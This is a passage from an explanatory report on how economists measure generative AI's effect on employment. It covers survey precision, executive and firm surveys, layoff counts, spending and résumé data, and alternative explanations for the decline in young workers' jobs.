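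Interviewers usually speak to one person, who answers for every household member aged 15 or over. They ask about the week that includes the 12th of the month and record the occupation of any job held the previous week, according to a Census Bureau notice in The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026). The occupation therefore comes from the household's description, not from an employer's list of job titles. A mother might say that her son "works with data", which could describe a data entry clerk or a statistician.

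Mistakes like this shrink the measured differences between groups. If 10% of the people in each of two groups really belonged in the other, a true 20-point gap would look like a 16-point gap. The mother might also describe the job differently the next month, which would make it look as if her son had changed occupation.

### Falling response rates

In 2013, 90% of eligible households took part. *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports rates of 87% for October 2015 and 69% for September 2025. A government shutdown then prevented the October 2025 survey, and the November rate was 64%, the lowest in recent history. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) reports a rate of about 66% for February 2026, still 3 points below September's.

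Miller and Pitts of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta think the November low may be partly because the Census Bureau did not send households its usual advance letters during the shutdown. They doubt that the later recovery is secure. Households that joined after the shutdown have mostly responded less than earlier trends predicted, and households that joined before it have made up the difference. The last of those earlier households will leave the survey by January 2027.

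A smaller sample makes every estimate less precise. BLS calculates in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) that one respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. A net change of fewer than 50 answers could move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. In April 2025, BLS loosened its standard, so a monthly change in that rate now has to reach 0.3 points, up from 0.2, to be statistically significant.

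The people who stop answering may also differ from those who continue. GAO found that studies of this problem had detected little bias in the unemployment rate, but none covered the years after 2021. Miller and Pitts cite research by Cai and Baker in which people who said they were unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to be missing from later interviews, which could make unemployment look lower than it is. This bias would distort a difference-in-differences study of AI only if it grew faster in exposed occupations than in others, because a constant bias would cancel out.

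BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer online from 2027, though GAO reports that a lack of funding may delay this. People may describe their work or job search differently on a web form, so BLS wants to run the old and new versions side by side for about 18 months to distinguish changes in the labour market from the effects of the new questionnaire.

### Studies of the whole workforce

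The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses the CPS to track the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. Its researchers argue in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if generative AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. A simple measure of change in the mix is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. If clerks fell from 30% to 27% of the workforce and everyone else rose from 70% to 73%, that share would be 3%.

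The Yale Budget Lab's first report, by Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and Lee, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widespread at work, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Shifts in the mix had still not clearly followed AI's arrival.

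This method is suited to large changes across the economy and could easily miss a loss among young workers alone. Suppose that 8% of workers are aged 22 to 25, that a third of them are in exposed occupations, and that 19% of those move to less exposed ones:

0.08 × 0.33 × 0.19 ≈ 0.005

The national mix would shift by only half a percentage point.

Bharat Chandar, one of the three researchers behind the ADP payroll study, published *Tracking Employment Changes in AI-Exposed Jobs* two months before the first version of that study appeared. SIEPR cites this work and the Yale report as evidence that employment in highly exposed occupations is fairly stable. The payroll records show the same stability for workers as a whole but a very different pattern for the young. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis of young workers in the CPS, the results were very noisy because few respondents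 fall into each combination of age and occupation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also names the much smaller sample as a limitation of the CPS.

Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, compared unemployment among more and less exposed workers in 2025, using five measures of exposure. Three measures showed no detectable difference, and two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, according to *AI and jobs, again*, a Noahpinion post by the economist Noah Smith. SIEPR used the same code to extend the analysis into 2026 and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

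Unemployment is an incomplete measure of displacement because it includes only people who are looking for work. If a programmer loses her job and becomes a delivery driver, she counts as employed in a less exposed occupation. If a graduate gives up looking and returns to university, he leaves the labour force.

Some CPS research does find an effect. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours in more exposed occupations. They measured exposure with scores that change as AI improves, based on task assessments by newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores might explain why their results differ from the others, since in a study of US counties, changing only the rating model changed the sign of the estimate.

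### Anthropic's study of unemployment and hiring

*Labor market impacts* (March 2026), by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, compares workers by how much people actually use AI for their tasks. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is hard to say which answer would suit it. Evidence of little harm could reduce pressure for regulation. Evidence of large effects would support the company's claims about how powerful AI is, and SIEPR notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs. Others can check the CPS half of the study because it uses public data, but the usage half depends on Anthropic's own records and classifications.

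Their measure, observed exposure, starts with tasks that an LLM could speed up according to the Eloundou ratings. A task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight if people hand it over completely and half weight if they work on it together with Claude, and the weights are then averaged by the time each task takes. Suppose a clerk spends 40% of her time on data entry that people hand to Claude, 20% on letters that they draft with its help, and 40% on visitors:

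0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5

Observed exposure is much lower than β, which is based on what AI could do. In computing and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33% and β is 94%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with workers with an exposure score of zero. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has grown only slightly since ChatGPT's release, and the increase is not statistically significant. However, the exposed workers earn 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them have graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. Unemployment rose much more among the unexposed during the pandemic, so the groups may also respond differently to an ordinary slowdown, which could hide an effect of AI or be mistaken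 for one.

Among people aged 22 to 25, unemployment in exposed occupations was also flat, but hiring may have slowed. Massenkoff and McCrory used the repeated interviews to calculate the share of young people who started a new job each month. The share starting one in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2% a month, while the share starting one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, hiring into exposed occupations was 14% below its 2022 rate, a barely statistically significant difference. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

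The young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found work elsewhere or gone back to college. Surveys also measure job changes less reliably than they measure employment, according to the study. On 8 March, Anthropic corrected the chart of these hiring rates, which originally had its labels reversed, TechInformed reported.

### The smallest change a survey can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a study would usually detect, and "usually" conventionally means in 80% of possible samples. For a change in the number of people in a group, it is roughly:

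minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(d × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁))

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of respondents in the group before and after. A count of n people has a chance error of about √n, or 1/√n as a proportion, and the formula combines the errors of the two counts. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors an estimate must be from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and 0.84, the further margin needed for 80% of samples to pass that mark. The result is in log points.

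The design effect, d, measures how much less precise a household survey is than a simple random sample of the same size. The survey is less precise partly because people who live together or near each other tend to be alike. With d = 1.5, a survey of 1,500 people is as precise as a simple random sample of 1,000.

Suppose a group has 500 respondents in each period and d is 1.5:

2.8 × √(1.5 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.22

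The smallest fall in employment the survey could reliably detect for this group is 22 log points, or about 20%. Each respondent represents 3,500 people, so the group represents 1.75 million workers and could lose more than 300,000 jobs without the survey reliably detecting it.

The real number of exposed young workers in the CPS is probably larger. If about 13 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs, roughly 3,700 of them are respondents in a given month. About 35% of those respondents, or roughly 1,300 people, work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The table applies the formula to groups of different sizes, again with d = 1.5. The last column assumes that researchers pool 12 months of data in each period.

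| Group | People represented | Respondents per month | Detectable fall, single months | Detectable fall, 12 months pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in one mid-sized occupation | 175,000 | 50 | 50% | 32% |
| The example above | 1.75 million | 500 | 20% | 11% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths | 4.5 million | 1,300 | 13% | 7% |
| A quarter of all workers | 41 million | 11,600 | 4% | 2.5% |

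These figures are rough, and a study that compares two groups can detect only larger effects, because the comparison group has sampling error too. Comparing the 1,300 exposed young workers with the other 2,400 raises the smallest detectable shortfall from 13% to about 15%. Falling response rates have also raised the thresholds, which are about a sixth higher in log points than they would be if 90% of households still took part.

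Anthropic's estimate of a 14% fall in hiring is barely significant, which puts it about two standard errors from zero. The standard error must therefore be around 7 points, and the minimum detectable effect about 20%. Estimates this imprecise tend to be exaggerated when they are significant. If the true fall were 7%, the estimate would be significant only in samples where chance made the fall look about twice as large.

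### What pooling months gains and costs

Pooling 12 months of CPS data gives less information than 12 independent samples would, because the survey interviews the same households repeatedly. Eight groups of households take part each month, and six of them also took part the month before. Over 12 months only 27 different groups take part, and most of them answer four times. If nobody's answers changed between interviews, 12 months of data would contain about three times as much information as one month, and the minimum detectable effect would shrink by a factor of 1.8. If the survey found new people every month, it would shrink by a factor of 3.5. People do change jobs, so the true gain is somewhere in between, probably closer to 1.8.

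The overlap also means that one unusual group can affect the figures for several months. In 2026, a new group joined with an unusually low participation rate (the share of people working or looking for work). In its *Labor Market Recap August 2026* (2026), Employ America expected the resulting drop in the national employment and participation figures to last until that group left the survey.

Pooling data to detect smaller effects may also dilute an effect that is just beginning. If employment in a group were on trend for six months and 12% below it for the next six, the yearly average would be only 6% below trend. Any period that includes October 2025 is also missing that month's data, and BLS calculates that a related change in the weights made the standard error of the national unemployment rate 6% larger than usual in November.

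### How to read "no discernible effect"

The CPS studies rule out a large wave of unemployment concentrated in exposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate they could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point between their two groups. Their method should therefore detect a rise in unemployment from 3% to 6% among the most exposed quarter of workers, which would be proportionally as large as the rise in national unemployment during the 2007–2009 recession.

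A difference of less than 1 point could still affect many people. The US labour force is about 170 million, so 1% of the most exposed quarter is about 425,000 people, roughly twice the 208,000 layoffs in Goldman Sachs's tally. The study might not have detected the 208,000 people laid off even if they had all come from the most exposed occupations and been unemployed at the same time.

A national shortfall of 19% in young workers' employment, as in the payroll records, should be just large enough to show up in the CPS when researchers compare broad groups. But the shortfall may be much smaller outside ADP's client firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change from 2022 to 2024 in the payroll records with the American Community Survey, a larger annual household survey. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data and 2.2 points in the survey,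 with an interval from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point gain. The CPS could not detect a 2-point gap even with a year of data pooled, so a finding of "no discernible effect" there is compatible with a small decline among young workers but is evidence against a very large one.

The missing intercept is a problem here too, because Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute a parallel rise in unemployment among all workers to AI. The national unemployment rate, which has a 90% margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points either way, would record such a rise, but the rate alone could not show whether AI, interest rates or something else caused it.

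## What do companies say when asked, and what do their spending and hiring traces show?

Employers know best why they hired fewer people. The official US job count, a monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of thousands of employers, records how many people are on their payrolls but not why the number changed, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* points out. Researchers therefore question executives, count the layoffs that companies blame on AI, or study traces such as card payments, job advertisements and employees' online profiles.

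### What executives report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the panels in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and a university runs the Australian one. The American and British teams recruit by telephone and do not pay participants, which helps keep out the people who pose as executives in paid online surveys.

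| Country | Firms using AI | Reported effect on jobs, past three years | Expected effect, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 65% | +0.07% | A smaller cut |
| Australia | 59% | +0.32% | Gains and cuts about equally common |
| All four | 69% | About zero | −0.7% |

More than 90% of the executives said AI had not changed the number of people they employed. About 63% expected no change over the next three years. Another 18% expected a cut of less than 5%, and 8% expected a larger cut.

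The averages depend on an assumption. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%:

0.18 × (−2.5%) + 0.08 × (−7.5%) + expected increases (about 0.35%) ≈ −0.7%

If the 8% of firms expecting a large cut had 20% in mind, the average would be −1.7%. A firm that planned to lose 6% of its staff would tick the same box as a firm that planned to lose half. This is a small problem while most effects are near zero, but it would become serious if AI began to replace whole teams.

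The pooled average also weights countries by the number of responses. About 2,500 firms responded in Germany and about 1,000 in the United States, although the US workforce is several times larger. Weighting by workers would give an expected cut larger than 0.7%.

British executives expected a cut of 0.8% in early 2025, and less than a year later they expected 1.4%. Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the survey every six months, starting in May 2026, and to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The figures above are nearly a year old, and AI models have improved a good deal since.

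### Why the share of firms using AI is 18% or 78%

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) has a much larger sample of about 1.2 million businesses. The Bureau splits them into six panels and asks each business to respond every 12 weeks. In December 2025, BTOS put the share of US firms using AI at 18%. A month earlier, American executives in the Yotzov survey had put it at 78%.

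*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, compares these two surveys with the Real-Time Population Survey, which surveys individual workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) adds a version of the Census figure that counts workers instead of firms.

| Who answered, and when | What counted as AI use | Share of | Result |
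|---|---|---|---|
| Firms (BTOS), September 2025 | Use in producing goods or services | Firms | About 10% |
| Firms (BTOS), December 2025 | Use in any business function | Firms | 18% |
| Firms (BTOS), November 2025 to January 2026 | Use in any business function | Workers, by employer | 32% |
| Workers, November 2025 | Their own use of generative AI at work | Workers | 41% |
| Executives, November 2025 | Use of large language models | Workers, by employer | 54% |
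| Executives, November 2025 | Use of any technology on a list | Workers, by employer | 78% |

Correct measures of AI use can differ widely depending on whether they count firms or workers. Suppose a town has nine firms with 10 staff each and one firm with 110. Only the large firm uses AI, and 44 of its people use it themselves. Then 10% of firms use AI, 55% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 22% of workers use it. Employment in the US is similarly concentrated in large firms, since firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ about 27% of workers.

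Allen thinks the survey results differ mainly because the surveys use different samples and units of analysis. Weighting firms by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. The other 46 must come from differences in the questions, in who answered them and in which firms chose to respond.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". An accountancy firm that used a chatbot only for its own marketing could reasonably answer no. The bureau revised the question on 17 November. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that it also began asking about 15 separate functions, such as finance and customer service. Reported use in manufacturing was about 12% in the new series, 7.5 percentage points higher than in the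 old one.

The new wording of the US question may still miss a lot of AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that five times as many European firms used AI for any business purpose as used it for production. The US figure only about doubled when the question changed. Allen suggests that businesses accustomed to the older, stricter question may still report only substantial use.

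The executives, by contrast, ticked items on a list that included robotics and machine learning for data processing, so a factory with welding robots and no chatbot could count as an AI user. The list also reminded them of uses that a general question might miss.

In late 2025, 10–11% of businesses answering the Census question said they did not know whether they used AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. The gap exists partly because staff adopt tools without any company decision. Some use goes unreported even by workers, because AI inside specialised software can escape their notice, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

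About 117,000 businesses responded during the Census Bureau's AI supplement, so sampling error is small. But the response rate was around 10%, far below that of the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. If firms with an interest in AI were more likely to respond, the results would be biased, and a larger sample would not correct that.

These differences also affect studies that compare jobs at adopters and non-adopters, because each question produces a different comparison group. Under the strictest wording, many "non-adopters" use AI, which makes the two groups look more alike, as with the Danish surveys.

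*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the latest Census figure at 25.0%, citing a December 2026 Goldman Sachs tracker. Comparing it with readings from before November 2025 would exaggerate the growth.

### What an executive can and cannot know

An executive can report how many people the company laid off, but can hardly judge how many it would have hired without AI.

Suppose a company with 400 staff usually hires 60 people a year but this year hired 48. Sales were flat, loans were expensive, fewer people quit, and all staff got a chatbot. To answer a survey question about AI's effect on hiring, an executive has to estimate how many of the 12 missing hires were due to the chatbot. She may not know about some of them, because a team leader whose team could cope without a new colleague never asked for one. Researchers using registry data can at least compare the company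 with similar firms that don't have chatbots, while the executive can only draw on what happened at her own.

Small effects will also tend to go unreported. If AI had reduced employment by 1% at every firm, a business with 50 staff would have lost half a job. Most executives would probably choose "no impact", and the survey average would be close to zero. Yet 1% is more than the cut executives expect over the next three years. The answers are therefore good evidence against large cuts at most firms by early 2026, but weak evidence against a general slowdown in hiring. Danish workers who said that chatbots had not affected their pay may have missed small effects too, but researchers could check their answers against the registers.

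Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected AI to reduce their headcount how they would make the cuts. The firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. If that has also been true of the past three years, most of AI's effect on jobs so far would be in hiring, which executives find hardest to judge.

Bonney and colleagues found that only 2% of firms in the Census survey reported AI-related employment decreases. About 66% of the firms using AI said they used it only to help people with tasks, and most of those that had replaced tasks had replaced only a few. Among firms in an earlier round that said AI had changed their headcount, slightly more reported an increase than a decrease.

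But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also shows that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI across more business functions or invested more in reorganising around it. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers controlled for both factors. In early 2026, 57% of firms using AI had it in three functions or fewer. The 2% could rise as more firms move from individual chatbot use to redesigned departments, but a correlation at one point in time cannot establish that.

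Yotzov and colleagues checked their panels' earlier predictions and describe them as accurate. In one sample of about 40,700 employment forecasts, a firm that predicted growth 10 percentage points higher than another's went on to grow by about 4.7 points more, so the forecasts are informative but imprecise. The check also tests only how well executives predict their headcount, which is easier than predicting how much AI will change it.

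Firms have both overestimated and underestimated their own future AI use. According to TechInformed, businesses in the Census survey overestimated the growth in AI use in 2023, but their predictions were close by late 2025. Lichtenberg reports that use is now 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months earlier. If firms are now underestimating how fast they will adopt AI, they may also be underestimating its effect on jobs.

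American workers predicted that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives who answered the same questions predicted a 1.2% cut. Workers may be hopeful, or may not know their firms' plans. Executives may feel pressure to present AI as a source of savings, a bias that Allen also raises.

Researchers can instead ask firms only whether they use AI and take job counts from official statistics. Two attempts at this produced different results. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and employment across industries in Europe or the United States. Goldman's economists report that US industries with higher adoption have had significantly weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing. Neither result separates the effect of AI from other changes in the industries that adopted it early.

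### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman's tally of 208,000 layoffs comes to about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg points out that the tally omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps a separate count of announced cuts:

| Month in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
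| May | 38,579 | About 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The November AI figure comes from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, and the October and November totals come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The figures mostly reflect when a few large employers announced cuts and how they chose to explain them, since AI's ability to replace workers cannot have fallen 97% between May and October and then risen 16-fold in a month.

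These counts overstate displacement if companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI, because the old tasks may then go undone. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, the money for them was going to AI.

Companies can also announce job cuts years before making them. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble recently announced that it would use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20–30% by 2030. Warehouse automation may also have little to do with chatbots.

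The counts also miss layoffs that employers do not publicly attribute to AI, a gap that disclosure laws are meant to narrow. Companies blamed a third of November's cuts on market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Some of those companies may have been confident that AI would cover the work. Goldman's model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, roughly twice the average rate of announced cuts. The model is meant to include jobs that employers never filled, so it matches displacement more closely, but its evidence is much less direct than an announcement.

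The low count in a growing economy may also be a poor guide to what comes later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, many of those employers could truthfully attribute the same cut to either automation or the downturn, and a tally of stated reasons would depend on which they chose to give.

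### Payments to AI companies

Spending records avoid relying on what companies say. Ramp, a US company that processes corporate card and bill payments, can see which of its customers pay AI suppliers, when they started and how much they pay. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked those payments to staff numbers from Revelio Labs, which builds employment histories from online professional profiles. The data cover 21,559 firms up to February 2026.

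A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers then divided adopters by how much they spent per employee in those three months:

- The top third, which averaged about $34 per employee per month, had 10.2% more staff than the comparison group over the two years after adoption, and 12% more entry-level staff.
- The other two-thirds, which averaged about $3, showed no significant change.

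The study's main strength is its comparison group. Adopters had been growing faster than other firms before they bought any AI. Median headcount growth in the previous year was 8.9% for heavy spenders, 5.4% for light spenders and 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later would, at a similar intensity. Across all adopters, the two groups had grown at nearly the same pace before the adopters bought AI.

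The heavy spenders match their comparison group less closely. Their headcount differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 earlier months tested, against none for the light spenders. The 10.2% gap is an average over all the months since adoption. It widens to about 21% after one year and 57% after two, though the last figure is imprecise because few firms have been adopters for that long. It seems unlikely that spending $34 a month per employee could cause so much growth. A start-up that has just raised money would hire people and buy AI tools at the same time, and the method would attribute the hiring to the tools.

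The sample also loses firms that shrink too far, because it includes a firm only in months when it spends at least $5,000 through Ramp and has at least five staff. The heavy spenders had only 27 employees on average, so some that cut deeply could drop out of the data. The same rule applies to the comparison group, so the direction of the net bias is unclear.

All three researchers work for the companies that supplied the data, Kharazian and Stevens for Ramp and Simon for Revelio Labs, and both companies gain publicity from the result. The working paper describes how unusual the adopters are. The announcement, titled *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026), made a broader claim, although most adopters in the study had no significant change in headcount. I read the results as evidence that some firms buy a lot of AI and still hire juniors, not as an estimate of how AI affected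 their hiring.

Ramp's records also cover freelance work, which payroll files and wage records leave out. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, found that firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT went on to spend less on freelancers and adopt AI more intensively than other firms. Each dollar cut from freelance spending was associated with about three cents more spending on AI. If AI did the same work, it did so at about a thirtieth of the price, but firms may have dropped some of that work or given it to their own staff.

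### Résumés and job advertisements

Harvard economists Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also used Revelio's employment histories but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about junior workers. Their data cover about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They had no spending records, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job whose purpose was to bring generative AI into the business.

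From early 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell behind that at other firms, and the gap was just under 10% after six quarters. Senior employment did not fall. Most of the junior decline came from slower hiring, as in the payroll records and the Danish firm study.

Both American studies used the same supplier's profiles, so their disagreement probably comes more from how they define an adopter. Few companies advertise for an AI specialist, and those that do tend to be large. A 27-person start-up with subscriptions for everyone is a heavy adopter in the Ramp study but may be a non-adopter in the study based on job advertisements. Both results could be right if small, growing firms use AI to expand while large, established ones use it to manage with fewer trainees. In Denmark, though, the shortfall appeared only at small adopters, so firm size alone does not explain the disagreement.

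The timing and sector of the decline also fit poorly with an AI explanation. It began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have reorganised their work, and it was largest in wholesale and retail trade, which does not have the highest exposure scores. However, British executives also expect some of AI's largest job cuts in wholesale and retail, at 2% over three years. They may know something that the scores don't capture, or shops may be under pressure for other reasons.

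Klein Teeselink (2025) used online profiles and job advertisements from the United Kingdom, but measured firms' exposure to AI instead of their adoption of it. He scored each firm by the occupations it employed before ChatGPT's release. Employment at highly exposed firms fell by about 4.5% relative to less exposed firms, and junior employment fell by about 5.8%. Highly exposed firms also became much less likely to advertise new jobs.

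This design has one advantage over the two American studies, because a firm's current hiring plans can affect when it buys AI but not its past mix of occupations. Its drawback is that the data do not show whether an exposed firm used AI at all. Software companies and consultancies were among the most exposed British firms, and they had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

People write online profiles for recruiters, update them late and may stay listed at an employer after leaving. Office workers are far more likely to have a profile than cleaners or drivers. Revelio reweights its data to correct for this, but reweighting cannot add people who never had a profile. A graduate who has not yet found a first job may also have nothing to list.

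## Did young workers' jobs decline because of AI or for other reasons?

Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, and changes other than AI also affected those jobs between 2020 and 2023. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Interest rates rose, many employees began working from home, and hiring slowed across the economy. Any of these could have reduced the number of young people in exposed jobs, even without AI.

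The usual test is to add a control to the regression, which compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones that are similar in some other way, such as the share of workers with degrees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with payroll records. The table shows how far employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth.

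| Control added | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Only the control for education makes much difference. But some of the controls measure rival causes poorly, so they can't fully rule them out.

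### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The earliest signs of trouble in AI-exposed jobs predate ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) uses monthly US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, which group claimants by the broad occupation of their last job. Dividing the number of claimants in each group by the group's employment gives a rough probability that a worker in it is claiming benefits.

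That probability is usually 20–80% lower in highly exposed groups, such as computing, than in groups with little exposure, such as construction. The advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, when office staff could work from home. It began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–2025. After ChatGPT's release, the probability in the most exposed groups levelled off.

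Benefit claims miss people who have never had a job, so the team also examined 10.6 million online profiles of graduates. Even before ChatGPT's release, 2021 and 2022 graduates were getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage. They were also getting fewer better-paid jobs, so the decline was not limited to AI-exposed work.

Earlier AI tools are an unlikely cause. GitHub Copilot opened to the public in June 2022, but it could only have affected programmers, and risk also rose early in legal, engineering and office support jobs.

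This is good evidence that something other than AI started the deterioration. It is weaker evidence about what happened later, because claims could level off while AI was reducing hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the exposed and less exposed groups were on different paths before ChatGPT, and they measure the difference. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young employment in the most exposed fifth moved as follows:

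- By mid-2020, it was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level.
- By November 2022, it was back at about that level.
- By June 2026, it was about 17 points below it.

The fall since the peak is about 30 points, of which 13 reversed the pandemic boom. Researchers argue that if the end of the boom were the only cause, the fall should have stopped in late 2022.

The speed of the decline gives less support to the AI explanation. The drop was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or a little over 5 points a year, and 17 points over the next 43 months, or a little under 5 a year. These are rough rates from rounded figures, but they suggest that ChatGPT's release did not speed up the decline. AI cannot be the reason the gap was already closing at that pace before the release, although the boom does not account for how far the gap went past its old level.

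Starting in 2022, US tax law also required firms to deduct research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues list this change as a possible cause but do not test it. The change should have affected programmers most, but leaving computer occupations out of the payroll data only reduces the gap from 19.3 to 19.0 points.

### Interest rates

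Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the decline in young workers' jobs to the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, which began in March 2022. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the answer. Using more than 238 million job advertisements, they found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply.

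They add that nearly half of the fall in young workers' jobs in software and customer service, the payroll study's two main examples, had happened by June 2023, before ChatGPT had a business version.

They argue that the link with exposure arises because exposed workers are concentrated in industries that suffer when borrowing becomes expensive. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Vacancies for exposed jobs also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

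Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied using a measure by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI are less sensitive on average than others. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive but has little exposure to AI. Controlling for interest-rate sensitivity therefore barely changes the gap, from 17.9 points to 17.8.

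That result is weaker than it looks because the interest rate measure used as a control is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries. The measure also has less occupational detail than the exposure scores and does not separate young workers from older ones. The 2022 rate increases may have hurt software companies that had grown on low interest rates in a way that earlier increases did not, and the control would not capture that.

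Frank and colleagues let the effect of AI exposure on unemployment risk vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, without assuming which occupations were sensitive to rates. Unemployment risk in exposed occupations appeared to rise strongly after ChatGPT's release, but the rise was no longer statistically significant once they included this interest-rate term.

Their approach has the opposite weakness. Remote work protected office staff from unemployment in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were near zero, so the interest rate term could pick up the end of that protection as well as the cost of borrowing. Tucker's estimate from Census Bureau data, that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of the fall in young workers' employment, lies between the two results. Higher rates probably did much to start the hiring slowdown in 2022, but no one has measured their effect on young office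 workers well.

### Remote work

Firms hire trainees partly as an investment, which remote work can make less attractive. Trainees need supervision, which is harder at a distance, and they may learn more slowly. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, set this out in a model where the value of a trainee to the firm is:

(output − supervision − pay + learning rate × value of an experienced worker) ÷ (interest rate + learning rate + quit rate)

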